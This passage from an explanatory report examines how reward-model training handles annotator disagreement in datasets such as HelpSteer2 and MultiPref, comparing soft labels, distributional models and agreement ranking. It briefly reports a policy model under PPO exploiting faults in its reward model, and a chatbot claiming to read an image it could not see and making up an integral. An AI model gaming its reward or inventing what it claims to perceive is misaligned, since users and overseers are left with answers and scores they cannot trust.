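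Language models used as judges have a similar bias. Zhang and colleagues gave one the standard instructions from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged, compared with 73.1% where they agreed on a preference and 42.6% for ties. When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A model trained to refuse whenever some users would want it to will therefore lose points on such a test, even though users disagree about whether it should refuse.

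For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks include only pairs on which annotators agree. This is compatible with their objection to treating disagreement as noise in training, because a test that marks answers right or wrong needs items with a right answer.

### What are the annotators for?

Wang and colleagues never claimed that all disagreement is error, which is partly why they set a fairly loose limit on the spread of ratings. Their filter is also easy to defend on practical grounds, because a regression reward model needs one number for each response. If three people rate a response 1, 2 and 4, it is hard to be confident in any single number, whether they disagree about a fact or the quality of a poem.

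The usual reply is that users will still ask for comic recipes and pet advice after those tasks are removed from the training data, and the reward model will score the answers using what it learned from less divisive tasks. If users disagree about these answers, the developer has discarded the only direct evidence of that disagreement.

Both arguments leave open what the annotators' judgments are supposed to represent. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

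- **Extension:** annotators stand in for the developer, who doesn't have time to judge every response. They should answer as the developer would.
- **Evidence:** annotators help the developer find something out. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or what a community thinks, such as whether a word is offensive.
- **Authority:** annotators have a right to a say in how the system behaves, as representatives of the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature".

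Suppose five people compare the answers about necklaces, and three prefer the short one. The table applies Coyne's distinctions to this vote, treating the two kinds of evidence separately:

| Role | What the three-to-two vote means | Does agreement filtering fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Some annotators have misjudged what the developer wants | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Some annotators are wrong, if there is a fact to be wrong about | Yes |
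| Evidence about preferences | Perhaps 60% of people prefer the short answer | No, the split is the finding |
| Authority | The short answer wins, if the group decides by majority | No, but a majority vote may be fair |

When annotators have the authority to decide, a developer can use the majority label without recording the split, much as a parliament can pass a law by a narrow margin. But the developer can't reasonably remove annotators for dissenting before the vote. Coyne argues that measuring agreement is out of place both here and when annotators serve as evidence of what a population prefers, because there is no reason to expect a population to agree.

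Many of the earlier projects fit one role better than the others. Coyne assigns InstructGPT the extension role because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's HH-RLHF is closer to the evidence role because its researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" meant.

Coyne does not classify HelpSteer2, but its detailed guidelines and the removal of annotators who often disagreed with others seem to fit extension. If the aim was to apply NVIDIA's idea of helpfulness consistently, filtering by agreement makes sense even for matters of taste. If that idea favors concise answers, for example, an annotator who rates them low out of personal dislike has misapplied it. But a developer with this aim should also compare the filtered labels with its own judgments, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries.

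The HelpSteer2 paper describes the purpose of such datasets differently, as helping models produce responses "aligned with human preferences". If that means the preferences of people in general, the annotators' ratings are evidence about a population, and removing the tasks they disagree on most distorts that evidence. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution. A developer that makes the important choices itself but credits them to the public may seem less responsible for the results than it is.

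Annotators can also disagree because they are confused about their role. Coyne points out that when instructions are vague, one annotator may try to guess company policy, another may give a personal opinion, and a third may imagine what most people would say. They could then choose different responses without differing in taste or making a mistake. Telling annotators whose standard to apply would probably remove some of this disagreement without deleting any ratings.

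For style, Coyne favours extension over deferring to the public, possibly combined with evidence about what customers like, because there is no correct tone for a chatbot and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk. Coyne recommends evidence for factual accuracy, evidence about community standards for offensiveness, and authority for politically controversial questions.

Developers may not need to keep disagreement between annotators just because most of it is about style. If Zhang and colleagues are right that length and format cause much of the disagreement, NVIDIA could choose a house style and treat departures from it as errors. Some users would get answers that are too long or too short for them, but companies make this kind of choice about products all the time. Disagreement about refusals is harder to settle this way, because a company's view of which political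 questions a chatbot should decline to answer affects other people much more than its preference for headings.

Because helpfulness mixes several of these questions, Coyne recommends that developers separate them and handle each differently. HelpSteer2 partly did this by collecting a separate rating for correctness, but its last filter used only the helpfulness ratings. A filter closer to Coyne's advice would require agreement on correctness and allow more disagreement about the rest. This might change little in HelpSteer2, where the correctness and helpfulness ratings are almost the same, but it could matter more in a dataset whose annotators distinguish between the two. Coyne leaves open how much weight each part should have in the final reward.

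Neither dataset would be a survey of users even if it included every annotation. HelpSteer2's annotators were all contractors in the United States. MultiPref's were recruited through the website Prolific, and people with graduate degrees made half of its judgments. Zhang and colleagues count 189 MultiPref annotators, while *ResponseRank* gives 227. If two of five such people prefer the longer answer, it doesn't follow that 40% of users do. According to Coyne, annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by them. Neither dataset comes close to meeting these conditions, so its dissenting annotators have a weak claim to a vote, though their annotations may still help a developer find requests on which users are likely to differ.

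## What can a reward model learn from disagreement that is kept?

A reward model can learn from disagreement how far apart to score two responses and, less reliably, which responses people will disagree about. Keeping the disagreement usually makes the model's predicted probabilities more realistic but changes its accuracy little. The evidence that language models benefit is limited, and none of it comes from human judges.

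### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who preferred each response, so a 2-to-1 vote becomes two thirds instead of a win for the majority. If $p$ is the share who preferred response 1 and $d$ is that response's lead in score, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

A majority label sets $p$ to 1. For the 2-to-1 vote, the two kinds of label give these losses:

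| Lead of the preferred response | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.35 |

A larger lead always lowers the loss with the majority label, but with the soft label the loss is lowest at a lead of $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). A lead of 4 then gives a higher loss than no lead.

Three annotations give only a crude estimate of what people prefer. If 80% of people prefer response 1, no single soft label can be 80%, but the labels average 80% over many similar tasks. Majority labels would average about 90%, which makes the preference look stronger than it is.

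In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry models on both kinds of label. They started from Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters and tested the trained models on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. The table below shows Brier scores on PPE-P. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

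| Training data and model size | RewardBench, soft | RewardBench, majority | PPE-P Brier, soft | PPE-P Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.234 | 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.276 | 0.291 |
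| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels give higher accuracy on RewardBench in four of the seven comparisons and lower accuracy in three, so neither soft nor hard labels are clearly better. Both 8B models do better with soft labels, but each model has only one score, so this could easily be chance. The smallest model does worse than random guessing when trained on MultiPref's soft labels.

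Soft labels improve Brier scores more consistently, especially on MultiPref, where annotators disagree most. All three models trained on MultiPref's majority labels scored worse than a constant prediction of 50%, because they had learned to make confident predictions about choices on which people differ.

This comparison still leaves out some of the most divided tasks. Fang and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each response and discarded every task with an exactly even split. NVIDIA had also filtered out the HelpSteer3 tasks with the widest disagreement before anyone could make soft labels from them.

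### Weighting pairs by strength

A developer can also keep every pair but give some of them less influence. NVIDIA's Scaled Bradley-Terry loss weights each pair from 1 to 3 according to the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues trained reward models only on HelpSteer2-Preference, and the one with this loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for the one with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Most of the gain came from Chat-Hard (80.3 to 83.5) and Safety (90.5 to 93.2), while Reasoning fell from 97.9 to 96.0. As in their test of the filter, each figure comes from whichever of several checkpoints scored best on RewardBench itself.

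Suppose annotators found one response much better than the other, but the model scores it 3 points lower. The plain loss is 3.05 and the scaled loss is 9.15. If the model correctly scores it 1 point higher, the scaled loss is only 0.94. The older variant that subtracts the preference strength inside the $\sigma$ gives 2.13 for the same correct prediction, and it did no better than the plain loss on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues say that annotators probably make more mistakes when they find a response only slightly better, so giving those pairs a low weight also limits the damage from errors.

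Unlike a low weight, a soft label sets a point at which the model should stop increasing the preferred response's lead in score. With a low weight alone, the pair's loss keeps falling as that lead grows.

NVIDIA would have gained nothing by making soft labels from its filtered preferences. In every task that passed the filter, the three closest annotations favour the same response, so each soft label would be 100%. A developer who wants soft labels needs the annotations from before the filter.

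### Predicting a range of scores

Soft labels cannot distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. Suppose annotators split evenly over two nearly identical answers about train times, and also over two poems, with half strongly preferring one poem and half the other. A Bradley-Terry model with soft labels should learn a reward difference of 0 in both cases.

Distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores, are designed to tell these cases apart. In the mean-variance model that Zhang and colleagues built, response A's score follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The difference between two responses is then also normal:

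$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people judging similar responses alike. During training, it rises with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. The model treats a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training brings the predicted shares of these labels close to the annotators' actual shares.

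Here is what the model would predict for two pairs with the same mean difference, 0, but different standard deviations:

| Standard deviation of the difference | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | under 1% |
| 3 | 31% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 31% |

The top row could describe the train times and the bottom row the poems.

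For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicts what share of annotators will give a response each of the five ratings. To measure how divisive a response is, they multiply the predicted shares of the lowest and highest ratings. A response with 40% at each end gets 0.16, and one that everyone rates in the middle gets 0. This measure misses milder conflicts, such as one annotator giving a 1 and another a 3.

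The table shows accuracy on individual annotations and AUROC for detecting pairs with significant preferences on both sides, where 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Older mean-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
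| Five-rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new mean-variance model detects disagreement better than chance without losing accuracy. The classifier detects disagreement best on HelpSteer2, but its accuracy is 2.4 points below the Bradley-Terry model's and 1 point below that of a regression model trained on aggregated ratings. With 500 test examples, even the larger gap could be partly due to chance. The older method ignores ties and the strength of preferences, and loses 11 to 13 points of accuracy.

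An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest. If a developer used the classifier to pick out the most divisive tenth of HelpSteer2 pairs, roughly 30% of those would really have significant preferences on both sides, compared with 15% of all pairs, and about four fifths of the pairs that do would go undetected. (This estimate assumes that the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width for divisive and other pairs.)

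No detector could reach an AUROC of 1 on this test, since the annotators are a small sample of the population. If a pair divides the population evenly, three annotators will all choose the same response a quarter of the time. The test would then penalize a model for correctly classifying the pair as divisive.

### Can pairs alone determine a variance?

Fang and colleagues argue that a mean-variance model needs more than a record of which response won. Such a model predicts

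$$P(\text{response 1 preferred}) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the means, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. If every mean and standard deviation in the model doubles, all the predictions stay the same, so pairs alone cannot fix the size of either.

That is not a serious problem by itself, because doubling everything leaves the ratio between two standard deviations unchanged, and that ratio is enough to tell which response is more divisive. The larger practical difficulty is that one pair provides little information. If 76% of people prefer response 1, the means could be 1 point apart with standard deviations of 1, or 3 points apart with standard deviations of 3. Comparisons with other responses could help distinguish these cases, but each HelpSteer2 response appears in only one pair,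 so the model has to estimate the variance from what it learned about similar responses.

Zhang and colleagues' newer model uses more information than the older method, which may be why it did better. Its cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.5 fix the scale, and how strongly annotators said they preferred a response shows whether a split vote reflects strong preferences.

Fang and colleagues' solution is to add two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. Each response gets a label that places it below both (bad), between them (normal) or above both (good). If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that the response exceeds each threshold, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

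$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response that exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 16%, respectively, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is about 4. Fang and colleagues recovered both the means and the standard deviations this way in a simulation where they knew the true values.

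On real data, however, the anchor labels came from models rather than people. Fang and colleagues scored each response with a small Skywork-Reward-V2 model or one of two DeepSeek V4 language models, then labeled the top quarter good and the bottom quarter bad. Each response has one label from one scorer, so the labels contain no human disagreement. The resulting variance may partly measure how hard that scorer is to predict.

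The table compares models with and without the Skywork anchors, in percent accuracy:

| Training data and model size | Test | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Mean-variance, no anchors | Mean-variance, Skywork anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 8B | RewardBench | 72.6 | 78.3 | 82.9 |
| MultiPref, 8B | PPE-P | 60.4 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | RewardBench | 87.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | PPE-P | 60.4 | 60.4 | 61.5 |
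| HelpSteer3, 3B | RewardBench | 79.4 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | PPE-P | 60.9 | 60.3 | 63.0 |

The anchors usually help, but on PPE-P, where people made the choices, the gains over soft labels are only 1 or 2 points. The 10-point gain on RewardBench with MultiPref may have little to do with disagreement. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so its labels pass on some of what a stronger reward model has learned. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same extra labels would have been a fairer comparison. But copying a stronger model cannot explain all of the gain, because the 8B model trained on MultiPref still reached 83.1% with labels from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scores only 81.7% on RewardBench.

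*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a similar approach, but its model predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of ratings instead of a normal curve. Optional labels of good, normal or bad tie parts of the scale to absolute quality. The paper argues that this can represent disagreement, because a response can have one peak at a low rating and another at a high one. But training on ordinary preference labels does little to produce two peaks. According to the paper's analysis, it moves the chosen response's probability towards the highest rating and the rejected response's towards the lowest. A more flexible model cannot recover the minority view if the labels record only the majority winner.

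### Ranking tasks by agreement

*ResponseRank* uses annotator agreement as a sign of how strong a preference is. For MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, it adds 1 point for each clear preference for the chosen response and 0.5 for each slight preference, subtracts the same amounts for preferences against it, and divides the total by four. Two clear preferences for the chosen response, one slight preference for it and a tie give a score of 0.625. If the tie becomes a clear preference for the other response, the score falls to 0.375.

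The reward model then learns to give pairs with higher agreement a larger gap in score. For two pairs, it maximises

$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}$$

where $d_1$ is the chosen response's lead in the pair with higher agreement and $d_2$ the lead in the other pair. The 1s come from a dummy item with a score of 0, which encourages both leads to be positive. Leads of 2 and 0.5 give a value of 0.46, and swapping them gives only 0.14. With one pair, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, so a developer can mix tasks that have several annotations with tasks that have only one.

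The method improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, by 3.0 points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. The results are averages of 30 runs with different splits of the data, which makes this the most carefully repeated result of its kind. Ranking pairs by how strong one annotator said their preference was improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Ranking by how quickly annotators responded did not work, perhaps because the recorded time included other questions.

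The new method needs 70% as many pairs as the ordinary model but 2.8 times as many annotations. Both models learned which response to prefer from one randomly chosen annotation per pair, but the agreement score used all four. Some of the improvement may come from detecting bad labels. If the random annotation was in the minority, the agreement score is low or negative, so the method gives that pair a small gap. A majority label would have corrected which response was preferred. Comparing the method with training on majority or soft labels would show how much the ranking itself adds.

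### Does the language model improve?

Zhang and colleagues did not train a language model with their distributional rewards. *ResponseRank* also leaves language models to future work, but it trains simulated robots and a driving agent, using differences in true reward as the strength signal. Performance generally improved, though often by less than the margin of error.

When NVIDIA trained language models with DPO, scaling the loss by preference strength barely changed the results compared with the plain loss. Scores went from 8.66 to 8.74 on MT Bench and from 52.8 to 52.9 on Arena Hard. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another automatic test of chat answers, they went from 40.4 to 41.0, with a standard error of about 1.7. NVIDIA trained these models on filtered preferences, so the results don't show the effect of keeping disagreement over which response is better.

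Fang and colleagues come closest to a real test. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using reward models trained on MultiPref. With majority labels, or with a mean-variance model without anchors, the language model soon got worse because it learned to exploit faults in the reward model. With soft labels it did not decline this quickly, and the versions with anchors did best.

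They also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. Soft and majority labels performed about the same. For the mean-variance models with anchors, ranking answers by a low estimate of their score, such as $r - 1.28s$, worked better than ranking them by the mean. Here $r$ is the mean and $s$ is the standard deviation. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 0.72, so it ranks below an answer with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which gets 1.42.

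All these tests used UltraRM-13B as the judge, another reward model that gives each response a single score, so they can't show whether people with minority tastes liked the answers better. Penalising variance could make things worse for those people, since it favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes over answers that some people love. A developer who wants a model to suit different users would need to test it with those users.

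### Predicting which tasks will divide people

Soft labels, distributional models and rankings by agreement all require several annotations per task, recorded individually. Nobody outside the project could have used these methods to train a reward model on HelpSteer2 until Zhang and colleagues published its individual annotations.

A developer can reduce the cost by collecting several annotations for some tasks, training a distributional model on them and using it to predict disagreement on the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the tasks it flags or treating them differently in training, but they tested the idea only on a benchmark. They ran their classifier on answers to WildBench prompts from five leading language models and inspected the 50 prompts with the highest average divisiveness. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused. Another 8 were underspecified. WildBench's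 automatic judge always preferred the response that complied, and responses that asked for clarification lost in 5 of 6 cases. Zhang and colleagues did not inspect 50 random prompts for comparison, so it is unclear how much better than chance the classifier does.

A developer should also keep some of the flagged prompts. One asks for the value of an integral in a linked picture. The judge gave an 8 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which thanked the user for the picture and claimed to read the integral, and a 3 to GPT-4-Turbo, which explained that it couldn't view images. If Sonnet had received only the link, it made the integral up. Removing the prompt would hide a fault in the judge that has nothing to do with taste.

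A developer could send flagged tasks to more annotators or to specialists, or write a rule for them, instead of deleting them. If the classifier flags a request that some models refuse, the developer can decide whether its model should refuse and tell annotators to apply that decision. Tasks with a low predicted risk could go to a single annotator, which leaves more of the budget for the others.

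Predicted disagreement also has an advantage over the real votes that NVIDIA's filter uses. When one of three annotators clicks the wrong button on an easy question, the HelpSteer2-Preference filter removes the task. A classifier that uses only the text isn't affected by the mistake, so it would probably keep the task. But it can miss an unusual problem that only the annotators noticed, such as a factual error in an otherwise ordinary answer.
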